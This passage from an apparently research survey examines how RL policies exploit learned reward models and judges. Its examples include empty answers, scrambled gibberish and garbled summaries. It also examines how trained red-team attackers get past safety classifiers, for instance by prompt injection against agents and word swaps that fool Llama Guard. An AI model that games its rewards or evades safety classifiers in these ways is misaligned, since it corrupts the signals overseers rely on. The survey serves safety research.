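Direct search and reinforcement learning both found responses that Qwen3-30B wrongly approved, but mostly different ones. Over 20 runs, the policy produced 13,190 such responses, and 88 percent of them were empty. Only around 230, less than 2 percent, resembled the chat formatting that the direct search had found. These counts fit a slight overlap between the two searches better than they fit Li and colleagues' claim that the policy converged on the flaws their search had discovered.

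The direct attack was also much weaker when it could not replace the answer. When Li and colleagues added the same strings to the end of a wrong solution, the share of questions on which at least one string worked fell to 58.1 percent for Omni-Judge and to 23 percent or less for the Qwen and Gemma judges. The wrong answer was still there for the judge to reject, whereas a policy can leave the answer out, as most of its successful exploits did.

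### Whether hardening carries over

Comparisons between scorers suggest that resistance to direct attacks is only loosely related to resistance to reinforcement learning, but in one experiment, hardening a scorer against direct attacks did reduce its errors during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B to reject strings that their search had found, then repeated the training runs. Wrongly approved responses fell from an average of 655 per run to 42 on one set of problems and from 665 to 27 on the other, and none of the 20 runs collapsed. Approved empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74.

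The fine-tuning was meant to fix a different flaw, but it also worked on empty responses. Many of the training examples were strings with no solution attached, labeled as incorrect, and the judge probably learned from them to reject anything without an answer. Zhao and colleagues' judge learned the same thing from shortened solutions.

Tamber and colleagues found a smaller benefit in ordinary chat training. They trained reward models on a mixture of gradient-guided swaps, typos, inserted sentences and small changes to the embeddings. This hardening cut HotFlip's success rate against the 3-billion-parameter model from 95.3 to 64.7 percent, but attacks with plausible words still succeeded 97 percent of the time. They also trained 8-billion-parameter policies with a KL penalty against hardened and ordinary reward models of the same size. The policies trained on hardened models drifted less from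 their starting point. With the lighter penalty, Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a separate judge, preferred responses from the policy trained on the moderately hardened model 46.3 percent of the time and responses from the one trained on the ordinary model 42.6 percent. With the heavier penalty, the figures were 46.1 and 39.9 percent.

Those margins are modest, and a judge's preference measures exploitation only indirectly. The moderately hardened model also predicted ordinary comparisons slightly better than the original, which could account for some of the improvement, but probably not all. A more strongly hardened model predicted them slightly worse than the original, yet the policies trained on it were still preferred.

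This kind of hardening would probably not have fixed Qwen's process reward model. The empty sentence that exploits it contains no mistake, so training the network to resist attack strings would leave the exploit in place. A fix would have to change what the score rewards. Tiwari and colleagues suggest checking the outcome as well as the steps, and the empty sentence would fail that check because it never reaches an answer.

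## How far does fluent text keep a policy away from nonsense that scores well?

A fluent starting policy keeps ordinary training away from most high-scoring nonsense, although reinforcement learning can find it. When Zhang and colleagues made a policy start from gibberish instead of English, a standard training algorithm found nonsense that outscored GPT-5's answers in all 800 test cases. Some policies that began in plain English also ended up writing partly garbled text, because the reward favored flaws or because training went too far.

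### Training on scrambled text

In the main version of the attack, the policy is the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes a normal reply to a prompt. A program then replaces each token of the reply with another token from the same vocabulary, using a substitution table that the researchers drew at random before training and never changed. If the table replaces "dog" with "Concat", for example, it does so in every reply. The reward model scores the resulting gibberish as an answer to the original prompt.

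Training used GRPO, a policy gradient method, with eight replies per prompt. Each update applied to the tokens the policy wrote, before the replacement. Over many steps, the policy learned to write text whose scrambled version scored well. Apart from the missing KL penalty, the settings were conventional, with 64 prompts per step and replies of up to 2,048 tokens.

In another version, the policy and the reward model come from different families and therefore number their tokens differently. The program sends the policy's token numbers unchanged, and they stand for unrelated words in the reward model's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 real user prompts and tested on 100 others, with eight replies to each. They attacked two reward models from the same series, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward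 models.

| Text scored | Llama-based: average score | Llama-based: share beating GPT-5 | Qwen-based: average score | Qwen-based: share beating GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.5 | | +8.1 | |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Trained policy, random table | +43.8 | 100% | +14.8 | 92.9% |
| Trained policy, mismatched vocabularies | +33.6 | 97.6% | +16.9 | 97.9% |

The low scores for random tokens show that these reward models do not favor strange text in general, so training had to find particular patterns. Before training, replies scrambled with the random table averaged −18.2 on the Llama-based model, and only 9 of 800 beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

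When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the trained policy produced, after scrambling, nonsense that mixed strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" with fragments of several languages. This text scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

Zhang and colleagues also checked which part of a reply earned the score, using the version with mismatched vocabularies against the Llama-based model. They truncated the replies at every multiple of 256 tokens and scored each truncated version. The shortest had negative scores, and longer ones had modest positive scores that fluctuated. The average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens but above 30 for the complete replies of 2,048 tokens, so most of the score came from the last eighth of the text.

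The researchers suggest that the reward model's reaction depends on length. But cutting a reply short also removes its ending, so the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of a particular ending. Either way, an ordinary policy would have trouble finding this exploit piece by piece, because a few hundred tokens of it receive little reward.

### The same optimizer from a different start

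No chatbot developer would train on scrambled replies, but mathematically the scrambling is close to a relabeling. Let S(y) be the scrambled version of a reply y, and let π₀ be the starting policy. Because the random table is one-to-one, training π₀ on the score of S(y) is the same as training on the ordinary score from a starting policy that gives each scrambled text S(y) the probability π₀(y). The optimizer and the reward model are unchanged, but this starting policy writes gibberish as readily as other models write English.

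The match isn't exact. The program turns the scrambled tokens into text, which the reward model then splits into tokens again, sometimes differently. The policy also loses some of what it has learned about language. It has learned that "dog" and "puppy" are similar, but the table turns them into two unrelated tokens. Losing this knowledge should, if anything, have made the search harder.

The attack therefore shows that policy gradient methods can find gibberish exploits in a good reward model. It also fits the earlier account of starting probability. The strongest string that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling had an average log-probability of about −10 per token under a fluent model, or one chance in 22,000. Suppose a run draws 512,000 replies of 500 tokens each, and every token of some nonsense string has that probability. The run would then produce a given pair of consecutive tokens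 from the string about half the time. It would produce a given sequence of three about once in 40,000 runs, and gibberish hundreds of tokens long would never appear by chance.

Moving the starting point also put good answers out of reach, because the policy's scrambled output would be English only if it produced exactly the nonsense that the table turns back into English. Its replies started at an average of −18.2, so training reinforced any gibberish that scored −10, then any that scored 0, and so on up to 43.8. For much of this climb, the nonsense scored worse than a decent answer would have.

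A fluent policy would have no such path. If its ordinary answers already score 10, training makes any nonsense that scores less than 10 rarer. Random tokens score far below that, and answers with a little gibberish in them probably lose points too. As with the repeated apologies, training can't reach an exploit in stages if the early stages score below average. This would be true even if the policy occasionally sampled a little nonsense.

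The experiment therefore can't show which matters more, the low probability of nonsense or the competition from good answers. A run with the same models but no scrambling or KL penalty would show how much protection a fluent start gives, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

### Paying a fluent policy to find flaws

Bukharin and colleagues left the starting policy alone and changed the reward. Their attackers also began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the reward models scored what they wrote without any scrambling. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from a second one, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T is the average score that R₁ gives the starting policy's replies to the same prompt. The attacker's reward is

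R₁ − λ·R₂ if R₁ is above T, and R₁ − C otherwise,

where λ is between 8 and 12 and C is large enough that the second case always pays less.

With λ at 10, an excellent answer that scores 2 on both models gets a reward of 2 − 20 = −18. A bad answer that scores 0.5 on the target and −2 on the other model gets 0.5 + 20 = 20.5. Most of the reward therefore comes from a low score on the other model, and the target's score only has to be slightly higher than usual. Good answers get some of the lowest rewards, so they no longer compete with bad answers that the target overrates. A fluent policy also writes mediocre replies quite often, so training can reinforce them from the first step.

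The attack succeeded on every test prompt, even by the strict criterion, which requires a far worse response than the usual criterion does. It was allowed four attempts per prompt and kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most. Ordinary training that ran too long succeeded on 7.6 percent of test prompts, and on 1.3 percent by the strict criterion. Replacing words with synonyms, an older method of attacking text classifiers, succeeded on 18.8 percent, but on none by the strict criterion.

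Success depended heavily on the details of the reward. When the researchers gave the two reward models equal weight, strict success on the training prompts fell from 93 to 16 percent. When they removed the threshold T, it fell to zero, presumably because the policy then wrote text that both models disliked.

They also attacked three leading reward models and found a different flaw in each. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron 70B rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and its Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. A fluent policy can easily repeat a prompt or leave out punctuation. Gibberish is harder to reach, but the policy still produced it inside long, otherwise readable text, without any scrambling.

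Human judges agreed in 83 percent of cases that the gibberish attack on Llama-Nemotron 70B had worked. The language model DeepSeek-R1 agreed in 71 percent, but Llama 405B agreed in only 24 percent. Bukharin and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge may overrate the same text as the reward model.

Attacks on one reward model mostly failed on the others, with some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. However, the method itself makes transfer less likely. The attacks on Skywork and Nemotron 340B used Llama-Nemotron 70B as the second model, so responses that it also scored too highly received less reward. Only the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B used a different second model, and they did not transfer to Nemotron 340B either, which somewhat strengthens the evidence for separate flaws. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method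 would miss a flaw shared by both of its reward models.

The experiment shows that starting out fluent doesn't limit a policy to sensible text when the reward favors other text. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where good answers still score well.

### Garbled summaries

An older experiment shows that ordinary training can also make a policy less fluent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) fine-tuned a language model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it against a reward model. One policy, deliberately overoptimized against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, summarized a man's post about wanting to learn gymnastics as "dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by more garbled text.

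All eight published examples contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and an invented word like "thoghtwise". Most end in a plea such as "pls halp". These patterns appear whatever the post was about, as one would expect when the policy uses the same weights for every prompt.

The researchers note that these summaries are low-quality English but still convey the rough gist of the post. The reward model compared each summary with the post, so staying on topic probably still raised the score, while bad spelling apparently lowered it only a little. Slang and pleas for help are common on Reddit, so the starting policy may well have written them occasionally. "Thoghtwise" must have been very rare, which suggests that a long enough run can reach unlikely words one at a time.

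The researchers also varied the strength of the KL penalty. As they weakened it, the reward model's predicted quality kept rising, but human ratings of the summaries rose at first and then fell. Starting from a fluent model kept this policy on topic and recognizably in English, while the penalty determined how far its English deteriorated. The reward model was small and dates from 2020, and a current one would presumably score the misspelled text lower.

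### Searching only among likely words

Some of a reward model's errors lie close to what a policy would write anyway, and Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, describe a way to look for them. Their method, REFORM, builds a response one token at a time. To find bad responses that score too well, they train a language model on reversed human preferences, so that it tends to give bad answers. At each position, this model proposes its five most probable next tokens. The reward model scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the search keeps the token with the highest value of

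score + α · log(probability of the token),

where α sets how much fluency counts. No weights change during the search. A mirrored version starts from a model with normal preferences and looks for good responses that score too low.

REFORM was better at finding good responses with low scores than random edits or variations written by another language model. It did only about as well as those simpler methods at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the kind a policy could exploit. When Pathmanathan and Huang allowed ten or more candidate tokens instead of five, they found more of these responses, but the text became less readable. They kept the limit at five to keep meaningless text out of the data for retraining the reward model.

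At least in these reward models, which were built on a 7-billion-parameter model and trained on data about harmful requests, such errors become easier to find as the search moves away from likely words. Some still occur among the five most likely words, where a policy could in principle reach them.

However, a response can be very unlikely even if every token is among the five most likely at its position. If the search picks a token with a 5 percent chance at each of 100 positions, the response has a log-probability of about −300. An ordinary response of the same length might have about −100 if its tokens average a little over one in three. A policy that samples normally would almost never pick such unlikely tokens at every position, although training could make each of these choices more likely if each one raised the score.

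Pathmanathan and Huang argue that training won't lead a policy toward odd text that the reward model happens to score highly, as long as the starting policy does not write such text. In best-of-n sampling, the only candidates are the policy's own samples, and in reinforcement learning, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting policy.

The argument is sound for best-of-n, which can make an output at most n times as probable as before. For reinforcement learning, whether it holds depends on how strong the penalty is and how long the run lasts, and the policy that wrote the garbled summaries also started out writing normal ones.

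### What a penalty on drift adds

The KL penalty strongly discourages long gibberish in a policy that starts out writing English. Under the best policy for a penalty of weight β, a lead of Δ points can offset a starting log-probability of about −Δ/β. The gibberish that scored 43.8 led GPT-5's answers by about 26 points. If each token of gibberish has a starting log-probability of −10 nats, this lead offsets fewer than three tokens when β is 1, and about 260 of its 2,048 tokens when β is 0.01.

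These figures are rough. The gibberish repeats itself, and a language model soon assigns high probability to a repeated pattern, so later tokens would add less to the penalty. Trainers also rescale scores in various ways, so the same β can make the penalty relatively stronger or weaker in different runs. Still, the penalty would have to be quite weak before a fluent policy gained anything from producing text like this.

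In the scrambled set-up, the same penalty would not have kept the policy near English, because it applies to the tokens the policy writes, before the replacement. A policy that stayed close to its starting point would keep producing scrambled English, which is gibberish to the reward model. This matters for a recent experiment that used the attack to compare two kinds of penalty.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, a separate team, propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence. Where the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), the Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

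log( average of (π(y)/π₀(y))^(α−1) ) / (α − 1),

with the average again over outputs drawn from π. Since it averages the ratio itself, raised to a power, a rare output whose probability has grown enormously can dominate the result.

The earlier example of heavy tails shows the difference between the KL and Rényi penalties. Raising the probability of some very high-scoring outputs from one in a billion to one in a thousand produces a KL divergence of 0.013 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 6.9 nats. Raising it from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in a million produces a KL divergence of 0.00003 nats and a Rényi divergence of 13.8 nats. For this kind of shift, the KL penalty shrinks and the Rényi penalty grows as the exploit gets rarer.

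Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Under a constraint on the Rényi divergence of order 2, the factor is proportional to R(y) − t, where t is a threshold, and outputs that score below t get a probability of zero. Suppose typical answers score one point above t and an exploit scores 27 points above it. The exploit's odds relative to a typical answer would rise 27-fold under the Rényi constraint and by a factor of about 200 billion under a KL penalty with β at 1.

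Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget bounds the gain in learned score, even for many heavy-tailed distributions. Their proof covers tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, but not heavier tails such as 1/x³.

To test the idea, they repeated the attack with mismatched vocabularies on the Llama-based reward model, adding penalties. The policy was a smaller Qwen model writing up to 512 tokens, and β was 1 throughout. They checked the results with another reward model that played no part in training. With the KL penalty, the Llama-based model's score kept rising as the policy drifted, while the other model's score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose together and leveled off, and extremely high scores were less common.

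The result is weaker than it looks. The other reward model is small and scored the gibberish without the prompt, so a rise in its score shows only that a second network also preferred the new gibberish, not that the text was any better. Both penalties also used the same β. Since the Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, it is the stronger penalty at equal weight, and the policies trained with it may have avoided the decline partly by moving less. Because of the scrambling, neither penalty kept the policy near English.

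Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary training. They trained a fluent policy with 1.5 billion parameters on its unscrambled text, using a small reward model for training and a stronger one as the check. They created heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses but makes the highest scores enormous.

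When the researchers exaggerated the rewards, the check score rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but was much more stable with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. They saw no clear collapse without the exaggeration, and they note that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Replacing the KL penalty may therefore make little difference for a policy that starts in fluent English and trains on ordinary rewards.

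## What do language models trained to attack safety classifiers find?

Trained attackers find both real failures in the model they test and mistakes by the classifier that scores its replies, and few studies have measured the proportions. In one study, a second model judged 29 to 47 percent of the flagged replies harmless. Trained attackers also tend to repeat a few successful prompts unless their training encourages variety.

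Red-teaming means searching a system for failures before malicious users find them. In automated red-teaming, a language model called the attacker writes a prompt, the model under test replies, and a classifier scores the reply for harm. The trainers want to find flaws in the tested model, but the attacker's reward in reinforcement learning comes from the classifier, so the classifier is a learned objective too. The attacker gets the same reward for a harmless reply that the classifier wrongly flags as for a harmful one.

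The attacker can't send text to the classifier directly, so it can exploit a classifier's error only by getting the tested model to write text that triggers the error. Chat models write fluent text, which should exclude most of the gibberish that reward models misjudge. But they also write many polite refusals, and some classifiers give those very inaccurate scores.

### From plain sampling to reinforcement learning

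In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a 280-billion-parameter language model to provoke a chatbot built on the same model. Their classifier was a smaller model fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to make chatbots say offensive things.

Asked only for a list of questions, the attacker wrote 500,000, and the classifier flagged 3.7 percent of the replies to them. Showing the attacker some of its earlier successes raised this rate and kept the questions nearly as varied. Fine-tuning it on the successes raised the rate by about as much but made the questions more alike. Reinforcement learning, starting from the fine-tuned attacker, produced the highest rates.

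The outcome depended on the weight of the KL penalty, which was 0.4, 0.35 or 0.3. At 0.4, the questions were about as varied and provocative as those written by paid human adversaries. At 0.3, the classifier flagged more than 40 percent of the chatbot's replies, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

A question nearly identical to this one appears among the successes from plain sampling, so reinforcement learning amplified something the starting policy already produced.

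Some of the failures were clearly real. The chatbot insulted users, and it repeated a joke about dyslexic people that occurs 546 times in its training text. A string search, with no classifier involved, found 1,709 replies that copied at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. Other flagged replies are more debatable, such as one in which the chatbot said it would choose invisibility as a superpower to spy on people. The 40 percent figure is the classifier's count. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier may produce many false positives, in which case people or other classifiers should check what it flags.

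### Why the prompts become alike

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, used a much weaker KL penalty, with a weight β of 0.001. Their reward was the classifier's probability that the reply was toxic, which runs from 0 to 1. By the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, a prompt that scores 0.01 higher than another has its odds relative to that prompt multiplied by about 22,000, so tiny differences in score largely determine which prompts the policy produces. Raising β made the prompts more varied but less effective, and no value made them both varied and effective. Sampling at a higher temperature helped only a little.

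They addressed this by also rewarding the attacker for novelty. One extra reward falls as a prompt shares more word sequences with the attacker's earlier prompts. Another compares the embeddings of whole prompts, which reflect their meaning. A third rewards randomness in the attacker's choices. In a test against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the attacker trained with these rewards wrote about 50,000 distinct prompts whose replies scored above 0.9. Four runs of plain reinforcement learning produced 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts.

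For targets that answer instructions, Hong and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for gibberish, measured by a public detector, so that the prompts would look like something a user would type. The KL penalty alone was probably too small to ensure this. Prompts in these experiments had at most 20 tokens. If each token of a 20-token nonsense prompt had a log-probability of −10 under the starting policy, the KL penalty would be 200 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.2 points at this β. A toxic reply can add up to a full point, and a random string is also about as novel as text can be.

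The gibberish detector is itself a learned objective, and it was probably too lenient. According to the paper, most of the generated prompts passed it, but several of the published ones ramble from topic to topic without making sense.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that attackers trained with novelty rewards still either collapsed onto similar prompts or stopped being effective. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards for differing from past prompts help at first but work less well as optimization continues.

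Lee and colleagues train the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to

p₀(x)^(1/γ) · exp( average log-probability that the reply is toxic / β ),

where p₀(x) is the starting policy's probability for prompt x, and β and γ set how much toxicity and naturalness count. With γ at 1, this is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty, for a reward equal to the logarithm of the toxicity score. The variety was therefore available from the ordinary objective all along, given a suitable β. What differs is the route. Lee and colleagues replay prompts from earlier in training and sample at varying temperatures, which keeps in play the rare kinds of prompt that an ordinary policy gradient would stop sampling.

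Even so, β and γ were hard to balance, so they went back to the starting model and fine-tuned it on all the good prompts found so far, weighting each one equally. The resulting attacks were more varied, and many also worked on models that had not been used in training.

### Giving every attack its own goal

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make attacks varied from the start. They had a language model write thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether a reply achieved it. The attacker earned reward when the answer was yes and when its attack stayed close to an example for that goal. In the multi-step version, it attacked the same goal several times in a row and earned more when each attempt differed from the earlier ones. One variant measured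 only differences in style, by removing the part of the embedding that encodes the goal.

The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal. OpenAI's moderation classifier labeled each reply as safe or unsafe. Variety is the average distance between attack embeddings.

| Attacker | Replies flagged as unsafe | Variety | Replies that achieved the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
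| Prompting only | 1% | 0.24 | not given |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0% |
| Novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 1% |
| Goal-specific rewards | 89% | 0.11 | 15% |
| Multi-step | 86% | 0.15 | 3% |
| Multi-step, style only | 79% | 0.14 | 3% |

Plain reinforcement learning didn't reward the attacker for pursuing the assigned goals, so its zero success rate at them doesn't show that the flagged replies were harmless. The multi-step attackers got half of their reward for success from the goal check and half from the moderation classifier, but they still achieved the goal only 3 percent of the time. Beutel and colleagues observe that these attackers often satisfied the classifier and largely ignored the goal.

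The variety scores also need some caution, because the attacks from the novelty-reward method looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their higher score. The attackers also learned to exploit the variety measure by adding arbitrary text, which made their prompts look more different from one another, and the team introduced a length penalty to stop this.

In a second task, the attacker hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs to divert the model from the user's request, and only the goal check determined success. The success rate rose from 2 percent with prompting alone to between 32 and 42 percent, while variety fell only slightly, from 0.23 to about 0.20. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may look successful because it has found a weakness in the grader, and call this an open problem.

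### Polite replies that score as toxic

The clearest examples of this come from Hong and colleagues' attack on Llama 2, a chat model that Meta had tuned heavily to avoid toxic replies. Meta's own test found no toxic replies, but the novelty-seeking attacker found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier scored as toxic. Hong and colleagues present this as evidence that the tuning was insufficient.

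None of the replies in the paper's 14 different examples insults or threatens anyone. Nearly all of them thank the user or apologize, then explain that the question makes no sense. One reply says that cats can't be friends with humans because they lack the cognitive abilities, and the classifier gave it a 98.7 percent probability of being toxic. The classifier was trained on a dataset of implicit hate speech, which probably contains many sentences about what some group of people cannot do or be. Replies with phrases like "children are not capable of" or "they do not possess" may have resembled those sentences. Some of the replies are silly or false, which is a flaw in Llama 2 but not toxicity.

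Hong and colleagues also had 16 people try to provoke the same model, in 100 attempts, and none got a reply that scored above 0.5. The researchers take this to show the strength of automated search. But the people were trying to make the model rude, and the published examples suggest that the attacker had found a way to get replies that one classifier scored highly, whether or not they were rude.

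GPT-4 independently judged thousands of replies from Dolly, a less guarded target, using a broad definition of toxicity that included anything likely to make someone uncomfortable. The classifier and GPT-4 both flagged 23.6 percent of replies, and the classifier alone flagged another 20.9 percent. By these figures, 47 percent of the classifier's flags were wrong. The paper also reports a precision of 0.71, which implies an error share of 29 percent, and the two numbers cannot both be right. Hong and colleagues note that their classifier's scores correlate at 0.92 to 0.95 with those of two other toxicity classifiers. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because classifiers trained on similar data can share errors.

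It makes sense that the better-behaved model gave the worse ratio. Suppose a classifier flags every harmful reply and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. About 93 percent of its flags are correct if the tested model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in five, but only about 5 percent are correct if it does so for one prompt in a thousand. Reinforcement learning amplifies whichever kind of flagged reply, harmful or harmless, the attacker samples most. As models become safer, an attacker trained against an unchanged classifier should therefore find more classifier mistakes and fewer harmful replies.

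Other groups have reported the same problem. Lee and colleagues report that attackers trained on a toxicity classifier of the same type earned reward from harmless replies, and that this happened less with Llama Guard, a newer safety classifier. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes an attacker meant to make a model state falsehoods. With a classifier trained on an existing dataset of true and false statements, the attacker settled on prompts that were neither true nor false. A classifier trained on the tested model's own outputs was harder to exploit.

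Current classifiers make fewer errors on ordinary text. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (2026) compares automated judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. The human majority agreed with 83.5 percent of the flags raised by a classifier from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, and the classifier missed 2.6 percent of the harmful replies. Three general chat models used as judges wrongly flagged fewer replies in most cases but missed between 35 and 94 percent of the harmful replies. An attacker trained against such a judge gets no reward for provoking the harmful replies that the judge misses.

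One in six is probably a low estimate for red-teaming, because these replies did not come from a policy trained against the classifier. Repeated attempts inflate success rates further, because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many samples. If the judge independently flagged 2 percent of harmless samples, 100 of them would produce at least one false flag 87 percent of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected success rates like those in published work for judge errors and found that they dropped significantly for several attack methods. It recommends collecting several flagged samples for each behavior before counting a success.

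### Current practice at the laboratories

In December 2025, OpenAI described an attacker trained end to end with reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against its browser agent. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger effort at the same company. The researchers started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a production model. They trained the attacker alongside a group of defending models, and it could test draft attacks on a defender before submitting one.

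GPT-Red's reward depends much less on a general harm classifier. In many tasks, a program can check whether the attack succeeded, such as whether the defender revealed a PIN. The attacker may edit only one designated part of what the defender reads, and an attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. Wallace and colleagues enforce the rules with a mix of programs and language models, and on inspection they found this mix highly effective.

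They added two filters for requests for disallowed content, which still need a graded judgment. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and merely ask for a translation or similar change. A classifier would correctly call the output harmful, even though the tested model had added nothing. The other rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation, which serves the same purpose as Hong and colleagues' gibberish penalty.

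Some of GPT-Red's successes are clear. It got an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. It also found more working attacks than human red-teamers in a set of scenarios from a 2025 competition. But in a similar exercise, its success rate against GPT-5.6, which had trained on its attacks, was below 4 percent.

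At this scale, the attacker still often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks when it trained with a single defender. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses pushed it to search for attacks that worked on each one, and attacks it found for one model often failed on others. The evidence for variety within a single task is the team's own reading of the attacks. *Active Attacks* (2025) also attributes the narrowing to a fixed target and classifier, and proposes an environment that changes as the attacker learns.

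Training the defender alongside the attacker may not keep attacks varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) alternately trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a small defender in three runs. After 24 attacker updates, the average distance between attacks on the same goal had fallen to 61–63 percent of its original value, and success on the first attempt had risen by 58–81 percentage points. Success meant a flag from a HarmBench classifier, so some of the gain may be false flags. Variety increased at first in two of the runs, to as much as 1.66 times the starting level, so a shorter experiment could have reached the opposite conclusion. Tava decided when to stop after looking at interim results, which makes the reported confidence intervals somewhat optimistic. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026),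 found that updating the defender delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, 2026) trained an attacker with a separate scoring rubric for each goal, written by a large language model. They then tested it on new goals, using detectors it had never trained against. Success rose there too, which is good evidence that the attacker had learned more than its judge's quirks. They saw little exploitation of the rubrics, but more exploitation when a single detector supplied the reward. Training did not make the attacks more varied, and adding a reward for variety made training unstable.

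### Attacking a classifier on purpose

In the work so far, the classifier scored the outputs and its errors were accidental. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small language model to attack classifiers by proposing replacements for a few words in a text. The model is trained with an ordinary policy gradient, and its reward is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct label. At attack time, a search deletes each word in turn to find the most influential ones, tries the model's top suggestions in those positions, and keeps whatever lowers the confidence most.

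They tested it on language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2.0 percent on one dataset and to 0.9 and 0.8 percent on two others, using 13 to 16 queries on average. The same search with an untrained attacker had already reduced accuracy to between 2.1 and 5.7 percent. As with the agent that edited images, most of the drop came from the search, and reinforcement learning improved the suggestions. Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct, because changing a single word in a short sentence can change the right answer, and the method doesn't prevent this.

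The results against chat models were mixed. Chen and colleagues trained the attacker to make Llama Guard 4 mislabel prompts, hoping that the same edits would make other models give harmful replies. The table gives the share of replies that the judge labeled safe, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. PAIR is an earlier method in which a language model repeatedly rephrases the request.

| Tested model | Judge | Trained attacker | Untrained attacker | PAIR |
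|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 4 | 82.0% | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | OpenAI moderation | 81.0% | 85.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama Guard 4 | 11.5% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI moderation | 42.0% | 61.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Llama Guard 4 | 92.6% | 97.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI moderation | 84.0% | 84.4% | 97.0% |

Training helped in all six rows, but the standard errors are about 3 to 5 points, and only the 19.5-point gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo is clearly larger than the noise. The newest of the three models was the most resistant.

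The choice of judge affected the results more than the training did. The trained attacker's measured success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 88.5 percent with one judge and 58 percent with the other. Which method scored higher on GPT-5.4 mini also depended on the judge. The search ends as soon as the judge labels a reply unsafe, so a false flag counts the same as a real failure. The paper reports no human ratings that would separate the two.

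## Does correcting the reward model during training keep the policy off its flaws?

Correcting a reward model delays exploits and makes them rarer, but policies in the published experiments still find some. In the three most directly relevant experiments, from 2025 and 2026, the researchers finished their corrections before the policy's own training began and collected no new human judgments during the run. There was a dispute in 2023 over whether such judgments would arrive fast enough.

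### Gleave and Greenblatt

The dispute began in the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, whose main author, Adam Gleave, also led the study of simulated athletes. The essay argues that most plans for making AI safe use helper networks to train or check a main model, and it treats training on a helper's score as an attack on the helper. It rates the incentive to exploit the helper as high for a main model trained on a learned reward model, but low for one that only imitates examples. Labeling new outputs can correct the helper, but the main model may find exploits faster than people can label them, or it may learn to fool the people as well.

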